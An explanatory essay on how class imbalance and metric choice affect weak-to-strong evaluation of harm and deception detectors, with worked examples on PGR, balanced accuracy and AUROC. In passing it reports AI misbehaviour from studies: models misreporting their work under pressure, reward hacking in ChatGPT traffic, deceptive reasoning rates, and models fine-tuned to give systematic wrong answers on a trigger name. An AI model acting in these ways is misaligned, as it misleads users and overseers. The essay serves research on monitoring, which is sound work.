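# Class imbalance and metric choice in weak-to-strong evaluation of harm detection

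## How weak-to-strong experiments on harm detection are built and scored

Weak-to-strong evaluation is a method in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers train a capable model on labels from a less capable model, then measure how far the capable model surpasses the quality of those labels. One task they can study this way is harm detection, in which a model decides whether a piece of text, or a log of an AI agent's actions, is harmful or deceptive.

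Harmful text is rare in most places where a detector would run, so a realistic dataset contains a few harmful examples and many benign ones. Because of this class imbalance, the same predictions can score very well on one metric and very badly on another. Researchers usually summarize a weak-to-strong experiment with the performance gap recovered, a fraction they can compute on any metric. How much a strong model appears to recover therefore depends on the metric, the cut-off for calling something harmful, and the share of harmful examples in each dataset, as well as on the models.

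### Three models and an analogy

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the design that later experiments follow. It needs three models:

- The weak supervisor is a small model. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on correct labels (fine-tuning means further training, on a narrow task, of a model that has already learned from general text). They then collected its predictions on examples outside its training data.
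- The strong student is a larger model that trains on those predictions, errors included.
- The strong ceiling is the same larger model, trained on correct labels. It shows what the student could have reached with good supervision.

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small model (the weak supervisor) stands in for a human, and a larger model stands in for an AI system whose outputs the human cannot reliably check. Developers currently train AI systems partly by having people rate outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where human reviewers could not reliably say whether the code is safe to run. Experiments use stand-ins because nobody can yet experiment on systems that far beyond their reviewers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) makes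 the same substitution.

A student trained to reproduce its supervisor's labels would be expected to copy the mistakes too. The hope that it will do better rests on the argument that a large pretrained model already has a good internal representation of many tasks, so the labels only have to identify the right one. For example, a model that has processed a vast amount of abusive text may separate abuse from ordinary rudeness before any fine-tuning. Labels that are right most of the time might then be enough to bring out that distinction.

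Burns and colleagues name two gaps in the analogy that could make present results too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, which would make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors are now. Also, many of the test tasks probably appeared in some form in the pretraining text, whereas the abilities of a superhuman system may not appear in any text. The second gap seems relevant to harm detection because people have written about insults and scams since the internet began, but hardly anyone has described deception by an AI system that people reading its output could not detect.

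### The performance gap recovered

With all three models scored on the same test data, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student 79% and the ceiling 82%. The student has closed 9 of the 12 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

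PGR is negative when the student scores below the weak supervisor and exceeds 1 when the student beats the ceiling. In this example, a student score of 67% would give a PGR of −0.25. A small gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling also makes PGR sensitive to measurement error. If the ceiling scored only 72%, the gap would be 2 points, and a one-point error in the student's score would move PGR by 0.5.

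*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, still uses PGR. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chat responses, and their best PGR was 0.23. A team of nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. These two numbers are comparable because the weak model, the strong model and the target were the same in both cases. Comparing either number with a PGR from another experiment is much less reliable. Burns and colleagues define a task as a dataset together with a performance metric, and changing either one can change the PGR of the same models.

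### What a harm detector is

A harm detector gives each example a numerical score, which should be higher for harmful examples. It then classifies examples that score above a threshold as harmful.

The score can come from a fine-tuned classifier. Burns and colleagues replaced a language model's next-word prediction layer with a small layer that has two outputs, one for each class, and trained the whole model on the labels.

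It can also come from a linear probe, which leaves the language model unchanged. As a model processes text, it computes a list of internal numbers, called activations, at every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe takes a weighted sum of them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) writes this as z = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. In that paper, a z above zero marks the token as harmful or dishonest. Scoring a whole conversation requires combining the token scores. In *AgentDecept*, a benchmark that compares what AI agents tell their users with what the agents did, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) take the highest token score.

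Probes take little compute, but they can be less accurate than fine-tuning. With correct labels, Burns and colleagues got an average accuracy of 72% from linear probes on a group of language tasks, compared with 82% from fine-tuning. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes also raise false alarms on honest responses, even in straightforward scenarios.

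A classifier's score does not determine the threshold. The default is usually 0.5 for a classifier that outputs probabilities and zero for a probe, but researchers often choose something else. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, set theirs so that the detector flags 80% of the attacks in its training data. Zhang and colleagues instead fix how many false alarms they will accept. A threshold can also become outdated when the underlying model is updated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), such updates changed the rate of false alarms at an old threshold, although the probe ranked examples about as well as before.

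In a weak-to-strong experiment, the threshold can matter before the student has trained. The student can train on the supervisor's predicted probabilities (soft labels) or on its yes/no decisions (hard labels), which already depend on a threshold.

### The metrics, from one table

Take 10,000 examples of which 100 are truly harmful. The prevalence, or base rate, is 1%. A detector with some fixed threshold produces these invented counts:

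| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful examples that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign examples that it flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Each rate uses a single row of the table, so adding a million benign examples of the same kind should not change either one.

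Precision is the share of flagged examples that are truly harmful, here 80 out of 575, or 13.9%. It mixes the two rows, so prevalence enters. With π for prevalence,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

If half of the examples were harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 94.1%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, show this effect with real data. They asked the language model Llama 3 to pick out toxic comments in a dataset where 10.78% of comments are toxic, then again after removing benign comments until the two classes were equal in size. Recall stayed at 98%, while precision rose from 28% to 76%. Their figures imply a false positive rate of about 30% both times, so precision rose because there were fewer benign comments to misclassify, not because the model got better at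 the task.

Accuracy is the share of all examples that the detector classifies correctly. The detector gets 80 of the 100 harmful examples and 9,405 of the 9,900 benign ones right, so its accuracy is 9,485 out of 10,000, or 94.85%. A detector that never flags anything would score higher, at 99%, because it would get all 9,900 benign examples right, even though it would miss all 100 harmful ones.

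Balanced accuracy removes that absurdity by computing accuracy separately for each class and taking the mean.

| Metric | Detector in the table | Detector that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0% |
| Precision | 13.9% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 94.85% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 50% |

All of these metrics need a threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. The 10,000 examples contain 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs of one harmful and one benign example. If the harmful example scores higher in 950,400 of them and there are no ties, AUROC is 0.96. Random scores give 0.5.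 If we keep only the yes/no decisions, pairs with the same decision for both examples become ties, even though the scores ordered most of them. AUROC for the table is then 0.875, the same as balanced accuracy.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a good result at any particular threshold. The probe for false claims in Zhang and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set for false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs (7 of 37). At 5%, it caught all of them. The exact figures are uncertain because there were few deceptive runs and the test counts false alarms per turn but detections per run, but the difference between the two thresholds is large.

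A detector whose scores are meant as probabilities is calibrated if about 20% of the examples it scores at 20% are harmful, and likewise for every other value. Suppose the detector in the table gave each of its 575 flagged examples a probability of 90%. It would be badly calibrated, because only 13.9% of them are harmful. It might still have a high AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the examples. Researchers can often correct such probabilities afterwards by rescaling them.

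### How rare harm is

Some kinds of misbehaviour are much rarer than 1%. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran automated graders over real ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, they counted 35.2 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 turns (0.035%). Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the developers wanted. Before looking at the real counts, the team had forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns from simulated conversations, so even a developer with its own traffic to study can misjudge prevalence by a factor of about 20.

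These rates come from a detector, so they are less reliable than they look. If a grader wrongly flagged one benign turn in 10,000, it would add about 10 false cases per 100,000.

Harmful behavior may be even rarer among OpenAI's internal coding agents. SecurityBrief, a trade publication, reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts among tens of millions of monitored runs, or under 0.01%. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system, and none of the real conversations reached the highest severity. An alert doesn't establish that harm occurred, and the count excludes anything the monitor missed.

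How rare harm is depends on what counts as harm, and a broader definition gives a much higher share. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, as reported by the Washington think tank AEI, about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 involved deceptive reasoning, compared with 2.1% of those from GPT-5-thinking.

The share of harmful examples varies widely across benchmarks. In the eleven evaluations of agent-attack detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that contained both classes, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In the datasets in Ghorbanpour and Fraser, the harmful share ranges from 10.78% (toxic comments) to 38.12% (hate speech). Zhang and colleagues pressured nine AI models to misreport their work, and the share of runs that their automated judge labeled deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus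 5 to 24.84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Researchers have good reasons to enrich a benchmark in this way. At 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns, they would need roughly 284,000 turns to collect 100 examples of calculator hacking, and 100 is still a small sample for estimating recall. Developers also select for difficulty. OpenAI built its "challenging prompts" tests around situations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Because the designers of an enriched benchmark choose its prevalence, that figure does not show how often the harm occurs.

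### Four datasets, four prevalences

A weak-to-strong experiment uses at least four datasets, and the share of harmful examples can differ in each.

- The supervisor's training set has correct labels. Its prevalence influences how readily the supervisor calls something harmful later on.
- The pool is the set of examples that the supervisor labels and the student trains on. Its prevalence decides how many harmful examples the student meets at all. For a clean comparison the ceiling should train on the same pool with correct labels.
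- The validation set is for choices made along the way, such as when to stop training or where to put the threshold.
- The test set has correct labels again, and all three models get their scores there.

Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept related examples, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half. They also kept the classes roughly balanced throughout, so prevalence varied little. Wen and colleagues likewise used separate training data for supervisor and student, and tested on two sets, one of which came from different sources.

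Burns and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking the student against a validation set with weak labels, because correct labels would not exist in the situation the experiment imitates. When harmful examples are rare, weak labels can misstate how common they are. If the detector in the table above were the weak supervisor, it would label 5.75% of the examples harmful when only 1% are.

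A researcher might train the supervisor on a balanced set, have it label a pool in which 5% of examples are harmful, and test on data in which 1% are. The PGR formula includes none of these proportions, so readers can't tell what they were if a paper reports only PGR.

### A running example

Real experiments change many things at once, so an artificial case in which everything is known is useful. Suppose that the scores of benign examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of harmful examples follow the same distribution shifted to the right by a distance d. A larger d means that the distributions overlap less and the detector separates the classes better. Here d is 1 for the weak supervisor, 1.5 for the strong student and 2 for the strong ceiling.

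Once someone picks a threshold t, the rest follows. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Then

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

recall = 1 − Φ(t − d)

| | d | Recall at t = 1 | Recall at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 1 | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Strong student | 1.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| Strong ceiling | 2 | 84.1% | 50.0% |
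| False positive rate (all three) | | 15.9% | 2.3% |

Among 10,000 examples with 100 harmful ones, a threshold of 1 gives each model about 1,570 false alarms. A threshold of 2 cuts that to about 225, but then even the ceiling model misses half of the harmful examples. These numbers are calculated from the formulas, not measured on real models. The shared threshold is also a simplification, because the scores of three real models would rarely be on the same scale.

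The two formulas do not include prevalence. Going from 1% harmful examples to 50% changes how many examples come from each curve but does not change the curves themselves. Statisticians call this label shift, meaning that the mix of classes changes while the distribution within each class stays the same. In real data, the benign distribution can also change, because "benign" covers many kinds of examples. In one test, Abbasi and colleagues kept attacks at 2% of agent sessions and varied only the share of benign sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. The detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

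## The case for balanced classes and accuracy

Fixing prevalence at one half is the simplest way to stop it from influencing a recovery figure. Accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, and a model that gives every example the same answer scores 50%. Burns and colleagues used balanced data in their language experiments, and several later studies have done the same.

### How the original experiments balance the classes

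Burns and colleagues took 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as grammar, sentiment and reading comprehension, and turned each into a yes/no task. Four datasets of moral judgements are the closest to harm detection. In one of these, the model decides whether an excuse is valid. None of the 22 tasks is to decide whether a text is harmful or deceptive.

A multiple-choice question becomes several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. The label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With four candidates and one right answer, only 25% of the examples would be labeled 1, so the team kept as many wrong answers as right ones for each question.

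Every question appears equally often with a right and a wrong answer, so a model can't infer the label from the question alone. This is stricter than balancing the dataset as a whole. Wen and colleagues took a similar precaution with their coding task, in which a model judges whether a program is correct. They balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, because otherwise a model could do well by answering "incorrect" whenever a problem looked hard.

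That removed one shortcut but left others. The AI agents in the same study learned to group the programs by which language model had written them, and some groups contained more correct programs than others. In harm detection, the obvious shortcut is the topic. If most of the harmful texts in a balanced dataset are about weapons and most of the benign ones are about cooking, a detector can score well without distinguishing a dangerous answer about weapons from a harmless one.

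For the remaining datasets, where one class made up more than 55% of the data, Burns and colleagues dropped random examples from it until the two classes were equal in size. One of their datasets, ANLI, originally has three answers: a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. They merged the last two. If the three answers were equally common, the merged class would hold two thirds of the data, and balancing would remove half of that class.

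The test sets also had equal numbers in each class. The weak labels were soft.

### The language results and what came after

The results date from 2023 and come from models in the GPT-4 family. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes. Burns and colleagues report a PGR above 0.2 on the language tasks even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a training term that rewards confident predictions raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

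Those models are old now, but the protocol is still in use. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question, train on soft labels and compute PGR from accuracy. Wen and colleagues also use yes/no tasks, but do not say which score they compute PGR from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports both accuracy and PGR for image classification. EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment on the 22 datasets with openly available models, but computed PGR from AUROC instead of accuracy.

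### Why researchers balance

When two classes are balanced, guessing is 50% accurate, so an accuracy figure means the same thing on every task. Burns and colleagues found that training students only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. A finding like this can carry over between balanced datasets because 60% is always 10 points better than guessing. In a dataset with 1% harmful examples, a supervisor with 60% accuracy would be far less accurate than one that never flags anything.

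It also makes recovery easier to compare across tasks. Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on science questions (SciQ) and on questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA):

| | SciQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Strong student, ordinary fine-tuning | 77.9% | 72.0% |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4% | 89.7% |
| PGR | 0.46 | 0.21 |

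The supervisors are about equally weak and the ceilings are close, yet the student recovers more than twice as much of the gap on SciQ. Both datasets have the same class balance, so the difference must come from the tasks, the texts or the kind of mistakes GPT-2 makes on them. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor, with 83.8% accuracy on SciQ, PGR stayed at 0.45. The comparison would be much harder to interpret if the share of right answers had also changed.

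The third reason is practical: a balanced test set gives a more precise estimate of recall for the same number of labels. Suppose a team can afford 10,000 correct labels. At 1% prevalence, it gets 100 harmful examples, and if the true recall is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 5,000 harmful examples, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. The estimate of the false positive rate becomes slightly less precise, with its standard error rising from about 0.2 to 0.3 points if the true rate is 5%, but the more precise recall estimate seems worth that loss.

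However, balancing the classes saves labels only if the team can find likely harmful examples before labelling, because dropping benign examples afterwards saves nothing. To collect 5,000 harmful examples from traffic with 1% prevalence, reviewers would have to read about 500,000 texts. In practice, a team would write harmful examples, generate them with a model, or use a simple filter to pick likely candidates. Each method can produce harmful examples that are easier to spot than those in real traffic, which would raise recall for reasons unrelated to balance.

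### Pairs as another way to remove prevalence

Pairwise comparison removes the effect of prevalence without discarding data. Researchers show two responses to the same request and ask which is better, instead of asking whether a single response is acceptable. Each pair contains one preferred response, so if the order is random, guessing is right half the time, whether bad responses are common or rare in the underlying data.

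Burns and colleagues used this format for a reward model, a model that scores responses so that developers can train a chat assistant to produce high-scoring ones. Their model gives each response a score separately. The predicted probability that people prefer the second response is

σ(score of second − score of first)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If the second response scores 1.2 and the first 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is 73%. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, since only the difference matters. Pairs therefore remove the threshold as well as prevalence, because the model prefers whichever response has the higher score. If the pairs consisted of a random harmful example and a random benign one, the accuracy would be exactly the AUROC.

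The paired format also allows a check that needs no labels and isn't possible with single yes/no examples. A model that prefers response A to response B should still prefer A when the order is reversed. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the agents built a training method that rewarded the student for predictions that were confident and consistent in both orders. The method reached a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences.

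Preference pairs have two drawbacks for harm detection. First, people may prefer the clearer of two harmless responses or the less harmful of two harmful ones, so a preference doesn't show whether either response is harmful. Second, both responses in a pair answer the same request, so a detector could give high scores to every response about explosives and still rank the more dangerous one higher each time. It would do very well on pairs but flag many safe answers once someone set a threshold for single responses. Removing the effect of prevalence doesn't guarantee good recovery either. Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on their pairs.

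### What happens to accuracy when harm is rare

The running example shows how much the results depend on balancing the classes. Its three models differ only in d, the distance between the mean benign score and the mean harmful score, which is 1 for the weak supervisor, 1.5 for the student and 2 for the ceiling. Suppose each model uses the threshold that maximizes its own accuracy.

With π for prevalence, accuracy at threshold t is

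accuracy = (1 − π) × Φ(t) + π × (1 − Φ(t − d))

The first term counts benign examples below the threshold and the second counts harmful examples above it. Raising t slightly gains some benign examples and loses some harmful ones. The best threshold is where the gain and the loss are equal. If φ is the height of the normal curve, this means

(1 − π) × φ(t) = π × φ(t − d)

For normal curves, φ(t − d) / φ(t) equals e^(td − d²/2). Taking logarithms gives td − d²/2 = ln((1 − π)/π), and therefore

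t = d/2 + ln((1 − π)/π) / d

On balanced data the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is d/2, halfway between the two means. As harm becomes rarer, the threshold moves to the right, and it moves furthest for the model with the smallest d. At 1% prevalence the thresholds are 5.10 for the weak supervisor, 3.81 for the student and 3.30 for the ceiling. The accuracies follow from the formula:

| | 50% harmful | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
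|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 69.1% | 90.1% | 99.000% |
| Strong student | 77.3% | 91.2% | 99.004% |
| Strong ceiling | 84.1% | 93.0% | 99.049% |
| Gap between weak supervisor and ceiling | 15.0 points | 2.9 points | 0.05 points |
| PGR | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

The three models are the same in every column. Only the mix of examples and the thresholds suited to it change, yet the student goes from recovering more than half of the gap to recovering almost none of it. Small departures from balance have little effect on PGR, which is still 0.54 with 45% harmful examples, so the 55% rule seems a reasonable tolerance. A prevalence of 10%, close to the share of toxic comments in the dataset that Ghorbanpour and Fraser used, already cuts PGR by a third.

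This happens because accuracy counts a missed harmful example and a false alarm as equally bad. At 1% prevalence, flagging a text raises expected accuracy only if its score is more than 99 times as likely for a harmful text as for a benign one. Very few scores meet that condition. Among 10,000 texts, 100 of them harmful, the ceiling would flag about 10 harmful and 5 benign texts, so it would get about 5 more answers right than a detector that never flags anything. The student would flag one harmful text and sometimes a benign one. The weak supervisor would flag almost nothing, catching only about one harmful text in 47,000. The student's d is halfway between the other two, but it catches only about a tenth as many harmful texts as the ceiling.

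A gap of 0.05 points is also very hard to measure. On 10,000 examples, the ceiling's lead of 5 correct answers has a standard error of nearly 4. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gap would take roughly 600,000 examples. On balanced data, about 1,500 would be enough, even if the two models made their mistakes independently. A PGR computed from plain accuracy on rare harm would therefore be close to meaningless in most experiments.

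### What balanced accuracy repairs

Researchers who want to keep a realistic dataset can compute balanced accuracy instead of dropping benign examples. With the thresholds at d/2, balanced accuracy is 69.1%, 77.3% and 84.1% at any prevalence, and PGR is 0.55 again.

Using balanced accuracy as the metric doesn't set those thresholds, though. If the researchers keep the thresholds that maximize ordinary accuracy at 1% prevalence, the balanced accuracies are 50.0%, 50.5% and 54.8%, and PGR is only 0.11. The metric weights the classes equally, but the detectors still flag almost nothing.

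This can happen without anyone intending it. A classifier trained on data with 1% harmful examples produces probabilities that reflect that rate. If they are calibrated, the default threshold of 0.5 maximizes accuracy at 1% prevalence. A team could train on a realistic pool, leave the default in place, report balanced accuracy, and conclude that its student had recovered a tenth of the gap, when moving three thresholds would have raised that to more than half.

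Balanced accuracy also includes a judgement about how bad missed harm is relative to false alarms. When 1% of examples are harmful, each harmful example counts as much as 99 benign ones, so catching one more is worth up to 99 extra false alarms. For behaviour as rare as the calculator hacking that Williams and colleagues counted, the ratio would be about 2,840 to one. That might be right for a catastrophic failure but not for a minor one, and balanced accuracy oddly sets the ratio by how rare the harm is rather than how bad it is.

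### False alarms and the reply from elicitation

The main objection to a balanced test is that its results are a poor guide to false alarms in deployment. If developers kept the thresholds that suit balanced data and 1% of texts were harmful, the ceiling in the running example would raise 19 false alarms for every harmful text it found, the student 29, and the weak supervisor 44. All three would be unpleasant to work with, which readers could not infer from a PGR of 0.55.

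A related complaint is that the standard tasks are too far from the problems people care about. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, by Ye and colleagues, notes that earlier work studied binary classification as an analogy rather than practical alignment tasks such as safety. It reports that students outperform their supervisors on these practical tasks too.

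Defenders of balanced tests can reply that Burns and colleagues designed the experiment to find out whether weak labels can bring out capabilities the strong model already has, not to measure how useful a detector is. On that view, prevalence depends on where the model is later used, and including it would only make the result harder to interpret. Someone who wants a usable detector can set a threshold for that use afterwards.

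One of their experiments supports the distinction between what a model has learned and how well it answers. Linear probes trained with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original strong model and 78% after the team fine-tuned that model on weak labels. The fine-tuned model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probes trained on it. Fine-tuning on weak labels had apparently made the correct distinction easier to extract from the model's activations, even though the model did not fully use it in its answers.

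I think the reply works for comparing training methods. If two methods use the same models and the same balanced data, and one recovers more of the gap, prevalence is not a reason to doubt the result. The reply works less well for the hope, raised by Burns and colleagues, that weak supervision might one day produce safety classifiers for aligning superhuman models. Such a classifier would have to run on real text, where nearly everything is benign.

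Setting the threshold afterwards may not be enough either. It is enough in the running example because the single number d determines how well a model does at every threshold, but real score distributions are not that simple. A balanced test mostly measures how well a model separates typical harmful examples from typical benign ones, while false alarms in deployment depend on the few benign examples with the highest scores. A student could match the ceiling on typical examples and do much worse on those high-scoring benign ones, and a test with a few hundred benign examples would probably not reveal the difference.

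Balancing the training pool by true class raises a different problem because it requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets this way before the weak supervisor labelled anything, but people without correct labels could only balance the pool using the weak ones.

Balancing the classes by the weak supervisor's labels gives a very different result when harm is rare. If the weak supervisor is the detector from the earlier table, it flags 575 of 10,000 examples, of which 80 are harmful. A team that kept those 575 and drew another 575 at random from the unflagged examples would have a pool that was balanced according to the weak labels. Only about 81 of its 1,150 examples would be harmful, a true prevalence of 7%.

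## The case for ranking scores such as AUROC

Both ordinary and balanced accuracy depend on each model's threshold. Researchers can avoid this by scoring only how a model ranks the examples. On this view, weak supervision has worked if the student ranks harmful examples above benign ones, whatever threshold is chosen later.

The main argument for ranking scores is that ranking texts correctly is harder than choosing a threshold. A student that scores nearly every harmful text above nearly every benign one has learned the distinction, and needs only a threshold to turn its scores into decisions. If its scores mix the two classes together, no threshold will separate them well. AUROC also makes it easier to compare three models whose scores are on different scales, because it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order.

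### Why AUROC does not depend on prevalence

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, write AUROC as a conditional probability. If two examples are drawn and the first is harmful and the second benign, AUROC is the probability that the first has the higher score. Prevalence affects how often such a pair comes up, but not which of the two scores higher, so AUROC does not change if harmful texts become ten times rarer and each class otherwise stays the same (label shift).

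In the running example, the difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one is normal with mean d and variance 2, so

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

| | d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 1 | 0.760 |
| Strong student | 1.5 | 0.856 |
| Strong ceiling | 2 | 0.921 |

With AUROC, PGR is 0.59 at any prevalence when calculated from unrounded scores. With plain accuracy, the same three models had a PGR of 0.55 on balanced data and 0.07 when 1% of examples were harmful.

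The 0.59 figure depends on using AUROC as the metric. The student's d is exactly halfway between the other two, so a PGR computed on d would be 0.5. AUROC gives a higher figure because it can't exceed 1 and rises more slowly as it gets close. Raising d from 1 to 1.5 adds 0.095 to AUROC, while raising it from 1.5 to 2 adds only 0.066. A PGR based on AUROC is therefore comparable only with others based on AUROC.

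AUROC is also harder to estimate when harm is rare. On 10,000 test examples, the student's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.004 if half of them are harmful and about 0.018 if 1% are. An error of 0.018 would move PGR by 0.11. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove a related bound on the probability that a model's AUROC on its training data differs from its true AUROC by more than a chosen amount. The bound is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)n), where p is the share of positive examples and n is the number of examples. Reducing p from 50% to 1% makes p(1 − p) about 25 times smaller, so the same guarantee requires about 25 times as many examples, other things being equal.

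*Intention Collapse* (2026) uses AUROC to measure how well a probe can recover knowledge from a language model's internal state, citing its robustness to class imbalance. AUROC's expected value doesn't depend on class balance, but an estimate from a fixed number of examples becomes less precise when one class is rare. The paper uses 200 examples per condition, and a harm-detection test set of that size would contain only two harmful examples at 1% prevalence.

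The invariance also applies only to the test set. Changing the share of harmful examples in the training pool changes what the student learns, which can change its AUROC. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that try to get correct answers from a language model without correct labels for the task. In one test, the training data were sequences of computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, and the score measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. The paper's datasets included two other difficulties besides imbalance, and existing methods did significantly worse on these datasets than on ones without these problems.

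### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise a larger student, Llama 3 8B. The team took the 22 datasets from the original experiments, used SciQ both with and without its supporting text, and added two more datasets, for a total of 25. The student trained on soft labels. The team decided when to stop training by measuring the student's AUROC against weak labels on a validation set, so the supervisor's mistakes could affect the stopping point too.

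All three models had an AUROC above 0.999 on four datasets, which the team excluded from its other results. PGR was positive on all 21 remaining datasets. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or on using accuracy as the metric, but the amount of recovery varied widely between datasets.

The team also trained two kinds of probe on the weak labels, using activations from the middle of the unmodified Llama model. One was logistic regression, and the other based each prediction on the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. Both did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on many datasets, with some extremely low PGRs, but they occasionally beat it.

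Using the probes to clean up the weak labels didn't help either. EleutherAI tried removing the roughly 10% of labels that a probe disagreed with most, and separately tried replacing the weak labels with the probe's predictions before fine-tuning. The team also had the student relabel its own training data twice, without consistent gains. They suggest that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. This is hard to check, because training the strong model on correct labels to set a ceiling can teach it new things as well as reveal what it already knew.

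The team's training method also included the term that rewards confident predictions. The term gave a higher PGR on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). It pulls the student toward its own yes/no decisions and sets the threshold at the median of the student's last 32 predictions, so about half of the examples always count as "yes". A training method can therefore depend on balanced classes even when the metric doesn't. This split is reasonable on balanced data, but on a pool with 1% harmful texts it would push the student to become confident that half of the texts are harmful.

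### What the four dropped datasets show

If all three AUROCs lie between 0.999 and 1, the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is less than 0.001, so an error of 0.0001 in the student's AUROC would change PGR by more than 0.1.

An ordinary test set can't measure such differences reliably. With 500 harmful and 500 benign examples, a difference of 0.0001 is only 25 of the 250,000 pairs. A single harmful example that ranks below every benign one puts 500 pairs in the wrong order and lowers AUROC by 0.002, which is twice the whole range between 0.999 and 1. One wrong label could do that. The team was right to drop these datasets, because their PGRs would have been mostly noise.

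Dropping them removed some of the most relevant evidence, though. Three of the four come from ETHICS, the collection of moral judgements that was closest to harm detection in the original experiments. Such a small model ranked moral judgements almost perfectly, which is surprising and may mean that the data contain a shortcut.

When harm is rare, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.999 can still produce many false alarms. With normal curves like those in the running example, this AUROC corresponds to a d of about 4.37, and a threshold that catches 95% of harmful texts would flag 0.32% of benign ones. A quarter of all flags would be false alarms at 1% prevalence, and nine in ten would be false alarms at the rate of calculator hacking that Williams and colleagues counted in ChatGPT traffic. Models with nearly identical AUROCs could still differ in ways that matter a great deal to the people reading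 the flagged texts.

### Recovering the truth from models that give wrong answers

AUROC is also common in research on the closely related problem of extracting correct answers from a model whose own answers are wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

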